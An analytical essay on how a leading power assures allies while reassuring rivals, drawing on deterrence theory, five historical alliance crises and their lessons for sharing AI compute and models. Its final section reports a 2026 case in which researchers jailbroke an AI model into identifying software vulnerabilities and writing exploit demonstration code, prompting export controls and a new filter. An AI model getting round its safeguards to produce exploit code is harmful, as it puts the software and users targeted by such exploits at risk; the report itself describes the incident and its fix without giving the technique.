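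Howard did think allies needed some assurance. According to Risso (2022), in *Deterrence & Reassurance*, he compared it to what a child needs from its parents, or an invalid from a doctor, against dangers that are remote but possible. He also thought American protection had worked so well that Western Europeans had become reluctant to contribute to their own defence. His first proposal was to put Soviet power and intentions into perspective. In the formula above, this would lower *a*, and so the confidence Europeans needed in Washington.

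Later strategists have sometimes inverted Howard's argument. Jeffrey Lewis complained in Arms Control Wonk's *Deterrence and Reassurance* (2009) that speakers at policy meetings were citing Howard to suggest that the United States might have to keep weapons it did not need for deterrence, such as a nuclear cruise missile supposed to assure Japan. Lewis thought sustained diplomacy and a clear explanation of how conventional forces could defend Japan would be closer to what Howard had in mind.

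### What partners learn from a protector's record

Schelling's work linked the credibility of a threat to a reputation for resolve. If he was right, a leader that abandons one partner makes its promises to all the others less credible. Daryl Press challenged this in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), which examined how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that they looked mainly at whether the opponent had the power and the interest to carry out its threat, and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. For example, Western officials still took Khrushchev's threats over Berlin seriously after he had let his own deadlines pass.

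Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) with statistics from many disputes, finding that states that had backed down were more likely to face further challenges. Records of crisis meetings may also understate the effect of reputation, since a state with a very strong reputation may never face a crisis. The most important limit here is that Press studied how leaders judge enemies, whereas a partner has to judge a friend, often years before any crisis, and may have little evidence besides the friend's record.

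In his 2025 dissertation, *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo tested how people in a partner country respond to an unreliable protector. He surveyed 1,268 South Koreans and analysed 642 responses after removing incomplete and careless ones. Respondents read about a powerful Country A with troops stationed in a smaller Country B, under an alliance closely modelled on the US-South Korea alliance. Country A had just held an election. In one version, the winner had run a divisive campaign and said alliances were valuable only as far as they served Country A's interests. In another, the winner praised the alliance. In a third, the incumbent won again and talked only about domestic policy.

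Compared with participants who read about the incumbent, those who read about the unreliable leader had almost 60 per cent lower odds of agreeing more strongly that Country A would come to Country B's aid. They had roughly double the odds of stronger support for reducing military integration between the two countries. They were also more inclined to think that restricting Country A's right to station troops would make Country B safer. This complicates the case for tripwires, since a partner that no longer trusts its protector may see foreign troops mainly as a loss of autonomy.

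The leader who praised the alliance did not inspire significantly more trust than the incumbent who never mentioned it. Participants may have assumed that an incumbent was reliable, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to assure partners with praise.

Leppo also found no significant effect on support for Country B building up its own military. The threshold formula would predict one, since a partner with less confidence has more reason to arm. But about 88 per cent of all participants at least slightly agreed with a build-up, which left little room for an increase. The survey has other weaknesses as a guide to how governments behave. It asked ordinary citizens about imaginary countries, around the time of South Korea's martial-law crisis of December 2024, and many of them probably pictured Trump.

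His findings on precise wording are mixed. In a separate experiment, students at the University of Georgia expected a state to suffer more reputational damage if it broke a precise agreement than a vague one. The South Koreans generally liked precise terms, but those who read about the unreliable leader were less convinced that such terms would make Country B safer. It may therefore be better to make a promise precise before the partner begins to doubt the leader.

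A leader may prefer vague terms partly because it fears entrapment. Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, searched every US military conflict since 1948 for cases in which alliance commitments had drawn the country in. Over 65 years, with more than 60 allies, he found only five plausible cases: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo. In all five, the United States had other important motives or limited its involvement. He also found at least four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which it reneged on a commitment, restrained an ally, or both.

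Beckley's conclusion should comfort Americans more than their partners. He attributes the low number partly to the loopholes Washington wrote into its agreements and its readiness to shirk burdensome commitments. He also acknowledges that his sample, which includes only conflicts, cannot fully show how often alliances kept the peace. *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler worry among critics, that alliances lead the United States to adopt its partners' interests as its own. Beckley's count could miss this, because a war fought for an adopted interest would look like a war of choice.

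Low entrapment risk and weak protection may both result from a power not needing its allies. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) argue that allies drag each other into war when each needs the other to survive, as Germany needed Austria-Hungary in 1914. (This is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who described the alliance dilemma.) The Cold War superpowers did not need their allies to survive, so they could limit what they risked for them. A leading AI power that can do without its partners is safer from entrapment, but its partners have less reason to believe it would fight for them.

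### Four views of restraint towards a rival

Strategists disagree about how a partner will react when its protector promises restraint to the partner's enemy, and their four answers lead to different advice.

**One view is that restraint lowers a partner's confidence.** On this view, a partner judges its protector by what it is able and willing to do to the rival, so every weapon or option the protector gives up weakens the partner's protection. The speakers Lewis criticised reasoned this way about Japan and the cruise missile. Glenn Snyder's account of conciliation lends the view some support, though he described only a tendency. Many Europeans feared Pershing II and would have felt safer if Washington had held back, which counts against the stronger claim that restraint always lowers confidence.

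**Believable promises to the rival strengthen deterrence.** As Yoder recalls, Schelling said that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if it also means "and if you do I won't". Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023) apply this in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, where they call for stronger Taiwanese defences and a more dispersed American force in the region, together with promises to Beijing. According to the Taipei Times (2023), Glaser proposed telling Beijing that Washington would neither support Taiwan's independence nor revive its old defence treaty with the island, as long as China did not use force.

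Supporters of this approach do not expect partners to welcome it. APARC's *This Is What America Is Getting Wrong About China and Taiwan* calls on the White House to discourage members of Congress from visiting Taiwan and to threaten to veto provocative bills, but expects "blowback" in Taipei. Supporters argue that Taiwan would be safer if Beijing had more to lose by attacking, even if the promises were unpopular in Taiwan.

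**Strength should come first.** In *Scared Strait*, Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024) agree that deterrence needs both threats and promises. But they think Beijing is determined to control Taiwan, so concessions will only invite further aggression. "Taiwan does not need to assure China," they write. "It needs to show strength." Santoro and Glosserman similarly urged the United States to rehearse retaking allied territory, invest in missile defence and conventional strike weapons, and stay able to fight at higher levels of escalation.

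Kuo and colleagues accept that China and the United States may be caught in a security dilemma, though they deny that China and Taiwan are. A promise not to use a decisive AI lead against China would concern the US-China relationship, where they think mutual fear may be real. Someone could therefore consistently support that promise and oppose any concession over Taiwan.

**Partners should build their own capability.** Supporters of this view argue that a state that can defend itself has less need to trust a protector. President Macron told European leaders in 2024 that they could not delegate their security to the Americans for ever. Hoell discusses shifting some nuclear roles and responsibilities to allies as a way out of the present crisis. Schelling's contrast between California and France supports this view, because a threat to defend one's own country is easier to believe. But he also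 noted that a small national force may not be credible if using it would bring the country's own destruction, and that some French commentators proposed solving this by putting their nuclear force beyond civilian control. For AI, the equivalent would be a partner's own models, chips and cyber defences, which most partners could afford only in part.

The best test would be a case where a leader made a believable promise of restraint to a rival and kept its support for a partner unchanged. If the leader also cut that support, nobody could tell whether the promise or the cut had alarmed the partner.

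| View | Partner's confidence after the promise | Rival's pressure on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint costs confidence | Falls and stays down, even if the rival is calmer | Could go either way |
| Promises strengthen deterrence | May dip, then recovers as the danger recedes | Falls |
| Strength first | Falls as the danger grows | Rises |
| Own capability | Depends mostly on what the partner can do for itself | Falls when the partner grows stronger |

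The most useful thing to watch would be pressure on the partner, such as military incursions, cyberattacks and economic threats. If pressure rose soon after a believable promise, that would count heavily against the second view. A fall would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a hostile rival that was growing stronger might also stay quiet until it was ready. The partner's confidence is harder to observe. Its military spending is a poor measure, since Leppo's participants wanted more spending however reliable they thought their ally was. Requests to loosen military integration or restrict the leader's bases would be a better sign that the partner had begun to doubt the leader's protection.

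## What past alliance crises show

No past crisis offers a clean version of that test, because governments that concede something to a rival usually change what they give the partner at the same time. Five crises come close enough to be useful. In each, a leading power tried to deter or calm a rival without losing a partner, and historians now know a good deal about what it told each side. The sample is small and skewed. The United States led in four of the five, and people remember these crises partly because they went wrong or nearly did.

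### Britain in July 1914

Britain had no treaty obliging it to fight for France, only a loose understanding and years of private talks between the two countries' military staffs. Grey wanted to deter Germany without encouraging France or its ally Russia to take risks. In 1912 he wrote that Britain could not promise to join France in every war with Germany, but would "certainly not" bind itself to Germany "not to assist France".

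In July 1914, Britain gave neither Germany nor France a firm commitment. Germany offered not to annex French or Belgian territory if Britain stayed neutral, but the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, refused on 30 July. The French ambassador got no promise until 2 August, when the cabinet agreed that the Royal Navy would keep the German fleet away from the French coast. Two days later, German troops marched into Belgium and Britain went to war. The historian Donald Kagan writes that until almost the last minute, "the British themselves did not know" what they would do.

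Could a plain statement have prevented the war? Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, thought so, and so did the historian Luigi Albertini. A. J. P. Taylor disagreed. Zagare and Kilgour defend Grey, and the arithmetic of their three-player game shows why. In their worked example, the Defender values a war at 1, seeing its Protégé lose the dispute at 2, and losing the Protégé altogether at 0. Let p be the chance that an abandoned Protégé would leave. Against a Challenger that is sure to fight, support is worth 1 to the Defender and abandonment is worth 2 × (1 − p). Keeping a promise of support is therefore in the Defender's interest only when

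2 × (1 − p) ≤ 1, which is the same as p ≥ 1/2.

Below that level, the Defender does best by staying unpredictable. Suppose it backs the Protégé half the time, and the Challenger values the status quo at 4, a war at 1 and the Protégé's abandonment at about 7. If the Protégé resists a demand, the Challenger can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4, the same as the status quo. Since the Protégé sometimes gives in at once, which is worth 10 to the Challenger, a Challenger that is willing to fight will always make the demand. One that would back down gets 0 instead of 1 from a confrontation, so it can expect only 3.5 if the Protégé resists, and it may hold back.

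On one reading, Grey's policy worked over Morocco in 1911 because Germany was hesitant, and failed in 1914 because German leaders had come to prefer war to backing down. The political scientist Timothy Crawford blames the 1914 failure on the strong allies that France and Germany could fall back on. Zagare and Kilgour reply that Germany would hardly have avoided a war with France just because it lacked Austrian help.

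They also doubt that Grey could have made the plain statement Sazonov wanted believable, because the cabinet was divided and the public favoured neutrality until the invasion of Belgium. Snyder is less forgiving. He notes that Grey did eventually warn Germany clearly, though too late to matter, so his domestic constraints were not absolute. Both seem right. Grey could have spoken sooner, but Berlin would have had good reason to doubt him. His wording was vague largely because his government had not made up its mind, so better drafting could not have fixed the problem.

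### The secret promise on the Jupiter missiles

The United States installed 30 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey in the early 1960s. They stood in the open and burned liquid fuel, so a surprise attack could easily destroy them. Criss (1997), in *Strategic nuclear missiles in Turkey*, recounts that a congressional committee called the missiles obsolete in February 1961 and advised against building the Turkish sites. That spring the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, raised cancellation with Turkey's foreign minister, who objected that parliament had only just approved the money. Kennedy let the project go ahead, partly because he feared that cancelling it would look weak after his tense Vienna summit with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

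On 27 October 1962, with Soviet missiles in Cuba and an American plane shot down, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed the missiles. *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (Dobrynin, 1962) reports that Dobrynin then asked about the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that the United States could remove them within four or five months, but that the president could not say so publicly because it would "seriously tear apart NATO". Three days later, according to *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding but returned a letter from Khrushchev that would have put it in writing.

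Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023), a reprint of a study of the declassified records, describes how the nine American officials who knew of the deal kept it secret from everyone else. Rusk and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told Congress that there had been no deal. When the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, raised the possibility, Kennedy and McNamara both denied it. Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Department of State Telegram 537 to the American Embassy Ankara* (1962) records that Rusk also asked that the ambassadors to Italy and Turkey not come home for consultations at the same time, to avoid raising suspicions.

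The Americans told Turkey that they wanted to modernise by replacing the Jupiter missiles with Polaris submarines, which would patrol the Mediterranean and be harder for an enemy to find. This explanation was true but incomplete. The Turkish defence minister warned that removing the missiles would damage his country's confidence in the United States. Turkey asked to put its own crews on the submarines, and Washington refused. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the United States finally persuaded the Turkish generals by speeding up deliveries of F-104 fighter-bombers, reversing planned cuts in military aid, and sending a Polaris submarine to visit Izmir, because a weapon nobody could see did little for morale. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, about six months after the promise.

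The trade did not stay secret. A rumour of it spread in Turkey in the mid-1960s, and Criss presumes that it came from the Soviet embassy. In 1970 İsmet İnönü, prime minister during the crisis, told parliament that his government had learned of a deal in 1963. In 1964 President Johnson had also warned Turkey by letter that NATO might not defend it if its actions in Cyprus provoked a Soviet attack. Turkish critics took the trade and the letter as proof that the United States was unreliable, and by 1970 Turkey had ended a 1954 agreement on military facilities and required its own approval for use of its bases. Criss thinks Kennedy's failure to confide in İnönü did more damage than the trade itself. She suggests that İnönü, an experienced diplomat, might have offered to give up the Jupiters if Washington had asked him early enough. That is speculation, and his government publicly rejected a trade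 when Khrushchev proposed one.

Historians also disagree about what the promise achieved. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, called it a "hedged promise", though Soviet cables published since then make it look firmer. But Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to retreat when he learned of the offer. If so, he decided mainly because of the public pledge on Cuba and the fear of war, though the private promise may still have made the retreat easier to accept.

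### The fleet that NATO never built

After the Jupiters were removed, it was still unclear how allies without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany, could share in decisions about using them. The United States proposed a multilateral force of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with mixed crews from several allies and an American veto on firing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) calls the plan anathema to Moscow, which feared any step that brought West Germany closer to the bomb. Lawrence Weiler, an American official at the time, recalls in the Arms Control Association's *Lawrence Weiler* that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until Germany's nuclear status was settled.

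Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join the fleet in December 1964. Over the next two years, American and Soviet negotiators worked out what became Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear powers promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and the other members promised not to receive them. This ruled out the more ambitious forms of the fleet. In return, Moscow stopped trying to outlaw NATO's existing practice of keeping American warheads in allied countries under American guard and training allied crews to deliver them in a war. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) calls the result a "double compromise", because the American position was already a compromise between Washington and its allies.

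The allies instead got a share in nuclear planning. At the Nuclear Planning Group, which first met in Washington in April 1967, defence ministers could discuss how NATO would use nuclear weapons. According to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), West Germany, Italy and Turkey attended the first meeting with Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Washington also gave its allies written answers about what the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not affect, including joint planning and the American warheads on their soil. It showed the answers to Soviet diplomats, who did not object, and published them in 1968.

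West Germany still disliked the treaty. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. West Germany signed only in November 1969, after a change of government, and ratified in 1975. Moscow still believed that NATO's practice broke at least the spirit of the treaty, though PIR Center describes Moscow's criticism as muted. The superpowers' larger gain was an agreement to discuss strategic weapons, which Johnson announced on 1 July 1968, the day the treaty opened for signature. Weiler insists that the timing was no coincidence.

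Accounts differ over how much Johnson gave up for Moscow's sake. The new British government opposed the fleet, France was hostile to it and Congress was lukewarm, so the plan might have died without any treaty. Like the Jupiters, the fleet was something Washington could give up with little loss. Under the costly-signalling theories discussed earlier, such a concession reveals little about the leader's intentions. It still mattered to Moscow because it addressed a specific fear about Germany.

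### NATO's missiles and the offer to remove them

American restraint towards Moscow helped to cause the next crisis. In a 1977 lecture in London, the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, argued that strategic arms talks would fix the superpowers at parity and make Soviet advantages within Europe matter more. The Soviet Union was then deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any Western European capital but not the United States. Schmidt worried that if the superpowers' long-range arsenals cancelled each other out, the United States might abandon its allies rather than risk its own cities to defend one like Hamburg.

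NATO governments spent about two years working out an answer, through committees in which European officials helped draft the plan. On 12 December 1979 they announced both that the United States would deploy 572 missiles in Europe and that it would offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles on both sides.

| Host country | Pershing II | Cruise missiles |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 108 | 96 |
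| Britain | 0 | 160 |
| Italy | 0 | 112 |
| Belgium | 0 | 48 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 108 | 464 |

Basing the missiles in more than one country helped assure West Germany. It did not want to face Moscow's anger alone, and had insisted that at least one other continental country without nuclear weapons take some of them. NATO also promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads.

Many Europeans were more frightened than assured, as Michael Howard wrote at the time. At least 250,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and about 550,000 in The Hague two years later. Women camped for years outside the cruise missile base at Greenham Common in England. Schmidt's own party turned against the deployment after he lost office in 1982. Moscow rejected President Reagan's 1981 proposal that both sides give up these missiles. When the West German parliament approved deployment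 in November 1983, by 286 votes to 226, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Negotiations resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By then the United States had deployed all 108 Pershing IIs and just over 300 of the cruise missiles. The two sides then destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors visited bases, watched the destruction and lived for years outside a missile factory in each country.

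Some credit NATO's firmness, arguing that the missiles gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing IIs to a pistol at his country's head. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued in 1991 that firmness could not explain the treaty without the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev. The dates partly support him, since Reagan's offer stood from 1981 and Moscow did not accept it under the threat of deployment or during the first two years of deployment. But without the deployment, the United States would have had nothing comparable to trade. The treaty probably needed both the deployment and the change in Soviet thinking, which makes it hard to copy, because a leader can choose only its own actions.

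Success did not end the partners' worries either. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan discussed abolishing ballistic missiles without consulting his allies, and Margaret Thatcher flew to Camp David the next month to secure a statement that nuclear deterrence would continue. The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

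### The Taiwan arms communiqué and the Six Assurances

When the United States recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which provides for Washington to supply Taiwan with the arms it needs to defend itself. By 1982 Beijing wanted an end date for the sales. In the joint communiqué of 17 August, the United States set no date but declared that it did not aim to sell arms to Taiwan over the long term, that sales would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually, leading to an undefined "final resolution".

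Taipei had learned the substance a month earlier. On 14 July, James Lilley, the senior American representative in Taiwan, met President Chiang Ching-kuo with instructions that the American Institute in Taiwan has since published. Lilley told him what Washington was offering Beijing, then gave him what are now called the Six Assurances: Washington had not agreed to set an end date for arms sales to Taiwan, consult Beijing on those sales, act as a mediator, change the Taiwan Relations Act, or take a position on sovereignty over Taiwan, and it would never press Taiwan to negotiate with Beijing.

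Along with the message, Washington promised to tell Congress by the end of August that Taiwan would continue co-producing F-5E fighters, and to transfer the first 23 of 66 F-104G aircraft bought from West Germany. It also promised to monitor Chinese military production and deployments, share what it learned with Taiwan, and treat any turn towards hostility as voiding its understanding with Beijing. According to the Heritage Foundation's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan and Their Meaning Today*, a further message by 16 August repeated the promise to monitor China but not the promise to share the intelligence.

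Beijing tested the arrangement before it was public. In a memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Chinese Communique, August 1982* (2020), Secretary of State George Shultz reported that Chinese officials had asked for a delay in the F-5E notice to improve the atmosphere. He advised against it. He also planned to show the text to Senate leaders before the president approved it, but give other allies only a general outline shortly before its release. According to boastful talking points in the same file, China achieved neither of its two aims, which were an end date and a promise on arms that did not depend on its own peaceful conduct. The talking points also describe "uniform amazement" abroad at this "miracle".

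Beijing did not accept that reading. The communiqué mentions China's policy of seeking peaceful reunification just before the American promise, and says that Washington made the promise with the preceding statements in mind. Reagan took this to make the promise conditional on that policy, but China had refused to link the two. The difference became serious in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which Beijing called a breach. Under the American reading, China's military modernisation could justify the sale.

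Taiwan's difficulty was with the wording of the assurances it had received. Its government asked to publish them to maintain public confidence, and Shultz agreed on condition that it did not connect them with Reagan. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan's Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) sets out three official versions with small differences. Lilley's instructions stated that the United States had not agreed to "take any position" on sovereignty, while the version for publication stated that it had "not altered its position", without specifying that position. Five of the six original assurances describe only what Washington had not agreed to by July 1982, so a later government could argue that they made no commitment about the future.

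The two cables stayed secret until 2020. Meanwhile, resolutions introduced in seven Congresses cited an assurance that is not in any of the official texts, a promise never to recognise Chinese sovereignty over Taiwan. Congress has mentioned the Six Assurances in 11 laws since 2017 without settling whether they bind later presidents. A pending bill would let Congress review decisions such as pausing arms sales or negotiating over them with Beijing. Trump called an arms package a negotiating chip in 2026, which shows why the tense of the assurances matters to Taipei.

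### Secrecy, consultation, compensation and checking

| Case | Secrecy | When the partner heard | Compensation to the partner | Could the rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1914 | Little to hide, since the cabinet had not decided | As the cabinet decided | Naval protection for the French coast | No |
| Jupiters, 1962–63 | Secret from partners and Congress | Weeks later, with half the reason | Submarine patrols, aircraft, more aid | Yes, the missiles were in plain view |
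| Multilateral force and treaty, 1963–68 | Private talks, public text | During the drafting | A seat in nuclear planning | Partly |
| NATO missiles and talks, 1979–87 | Public | Before the decision, which it helped to make | The missiles, and a say in the talks | Yes, by inspection after 1987 |
| Taiwan, 1982 | Public communiqué, assurances half secret | A month before | Aircraft and the Six Assurances | Deliveries yes, "quality" hardly |

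Keeping the promise secret from the partner worked in the short run, because Kennedy could settle the crisis in a day without waiting for a NATO debate that might have failed. But it gave Moscow a secret that could embarrass Washington in Ankara, and Moscow seems to have used it. Secrecy also hurt the rival, because Khrushchev could not show his colleagues' critics what he had won. Atomic Photographers quotes Dobrynin as saying that the Soviet leadership took the outcome as a blow "bordering on humiliation". A rival that looks beaten may be less willing or able to make the next agreement.

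The effect of consultation is harder to judge. NATO's consultation in 1979 was the most thorough, yet the largest protests followed it. NATO's committees had won over governments but not voters, and most of those governments kept to the decision. Chiang had a month's notice but no say. Turkey had neither notice nor a say, and its relations with Washington suffered the most, although the dispute over Cyprus would have strained them anyway.

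Compensation worked best when the partner and the rival cared about different things. Vice President Johnson saw this during the Cuban crisis, when he suggested telling the Turks that Polaris would give them "more protection than ever" with "less advertising". Moscow objected to vulnerable missiles next to its border, and Turkey wanted protection against attack, so submarines could satisfy both. The Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany a say in nuclear planning without giving it the control over nuclear weapons that Moscow feared. In 1982, however, Beijing wanted an end to the same arms sales that Taipei depended on, so the diplomats had to rely on ambiguous wording, which the parties still argue about.

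The rival's ability to check a promise did not guarantee agreement. In 1983, nobody doubted that inspectors could count missiles, yet the talks collapsed. Some promises also held without much checking. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors visit the civilian nuclear plants of countries without the bomb, but Moscow has no right to inspect American warheads in Germany. Moscow could see that NATO had built no fleet, but had to take most of the rest on trust. It helped that the United States had its own reasons to keep control of its warheads, and that Kennedy had ordered electronic locks on those in Europe.

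### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Jupiter missiles, which stood some 18 metres tall on open launch pads, were easier to observe than a trained AI model. A model is a set of files that a developer can copy, hide or alter, and an observer who could count every copy still wouldn't know what the model could do. The chips and data centres that run models are easier to see, which makes them the nearest equivalent to launchers. But better software can make the same chips far more capable, whereas a missile's range does not change while it sits in its silo. Counting chips would therefore verify only one of the things a rival fears.

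Cheating would also matter more with AI than it did with missiles. If Kennedy had secretly left all 15 Jupiters in Turkey, or the United States had later hidden a few dozen Pershing IIs, the Soviet Union would still have had its own arsenal and the balance would hardly have changed. Rivals could therefore tolerate imperfect checks. But if AI can give a decisive strategic advantage at all, one concealed model might be enough to upset the balance. A rival that fears such an advantage would want much stronger proof than Moscow ever got.

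AI models change faster than the weapons in these crises did. Removing the Jupiters took six months. NATO took eight years to get from its 1979 decision to a treaty, and the superpowers needed more than three years after that to destroy the missiles, which had not changed in the meantime. Leading developers now release stronger models every few months, so an eight-year negotiation over a named model or a fixed level of capability would produce a promise about something long out of date.

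The 1982 ceiling on US arms sales to Taiwan shows how a promise to a rival could hurt a partner. If a country leading in AI promised a rival never to supply its partner with AI better than that of "recent years", and kept its word, the partner would soon be defending its networks with obsolete models against current ones. If the country raised the ceiling as technology improved, the rival would gain very little from the promise. Washington faced a mild form of this problem with fighter aircraft. It adjusted the financial limit for inflation, and American companies helped Taiwan develop its own fighter, which Washington could treat as a transfer of technology instead of a sale of weapons. It would be even easier to get around a limit on AI hardware by transferring know-how.

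Private ownership changes who can make the promise. Governments owned the weapons in the three nuclear cases and controlled weapons exports in the fourth American case. Companies build and own the leading AI models, sell access to them worldwide and decide much of what the models will do. A government can restrict exports or order a company to withdraw a model, but it can hardly do so quietly, because customers would notice. When McNamara put a Pentagon lawyer, John McNaughton, in charge of removing the Jupiters, he told him not to ask why. A president who wanted to retire a widely used model as a private favour to Beijing would have to give its developer some explanation, and partners whose systems ran on the model would immediately ask for one too.

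## Sharing compute and models with partners

On 12 June 2026 the US government cut its partners off from two of the world's most capable AI models, with no notice and almost no explanation. The partners could do little because the models ran on computers that an American company controlled. A partner with its own copy could have kept using them, so how well a leader's sharing assures a partner depends on who can end it.

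### Five ways to share

Once a partner has bought chips, the leader can refuse later orders, spare parts and software updates, but the chips already delivered keep working unless the maker built in a way to disable them. The partner still needs a capable model to run on them.

The leader's companies can instead build data centres on the partner's territory. The operator can shut down the machines from abroad, and the host government can cut the power or seize the building, so each side has some leverage over the other. An attack on an American data centre would also give Washington a reason of its own to respond, though a much weaker one than the death of American soldiers. The host also bears the local burdens. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes mass protests in the Philippines against a planned AI and manufacturing hub that could use up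 to 90 million litres of water a day.

Remote access to computing power lets a partner rent time on chips in someone else's data centre and run its own software there. Access to a model lets the partner send requests over the internet to a model that the developer runs, and the developer can filter or refuse those requests. Custody of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gives the partner the most independence, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer.

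| What the leader shares | Who can switch it off | What the partner gains | What a rival sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The partner; the leader can only stop further supplies | Years of computing power under its own control | A lasting transfer, with a risk of resale |
| Data centres on the partner's soil | The operator, the leader's government or the host | Local capacity and some hold over the operator | A large, visible site that could serve military users |
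| Remote computing power | The provider or its government, within hours | Capacity without the cost of building it | Very little |
| Access to models | The developer or its government, within hours | The strongest models, with the developer's safeguards | Very little |
| Custody of weights | The partner; the leader can only stop updates | A model that keeps working in a crisis | A powerful model that the leader can no longer restrain |

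The forms of sharing that a leader can most easily revoke assure a partner least. They don't necessarily reassure a rival more, because the leader can grant access as quickly as it can withdraw it. Keeping every copy of a model at home also doesn't reduce the rival's fear of the leader itself.

Until June 2026, American export law seemed not to cover remote access. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. A January 2025 rule extended controls to model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. The department then acted as if it already had the authority to regulate remote access, while Congress was still considering a bill to grant it.

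### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work in the Project Glasswing programme.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times (2026), relaying Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. It would last "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

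Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The second power is aimed at rivals, but Lutnick applied the order to every foreigner, including citizens of America's closest allies, a scope Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

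Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government did not publish its reasons. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence and understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

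Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the administration gave a different account. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the controls on the company's reaction when the government raised its concerns. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) mentions a further suspicion that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had already designated a supply-chain risk in February.

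A foreign government could prepare for another cut-off only if it knew what would cause one. Accounts of the last cut-off differed, so the possible causes now included a technical flaw, a company's manners and a domestic quarrel.

Allies objected quickly. On 14 June the European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The British government spent that weekend asking the White House to restore British access. Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*, reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance". Britain lost access on security grounds even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

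Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic said these were American organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it had become unavailable. Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners in Project Glasswing.

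Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them, and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Lutnick's talk of ensuring Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026) would reassure few foreign customers.

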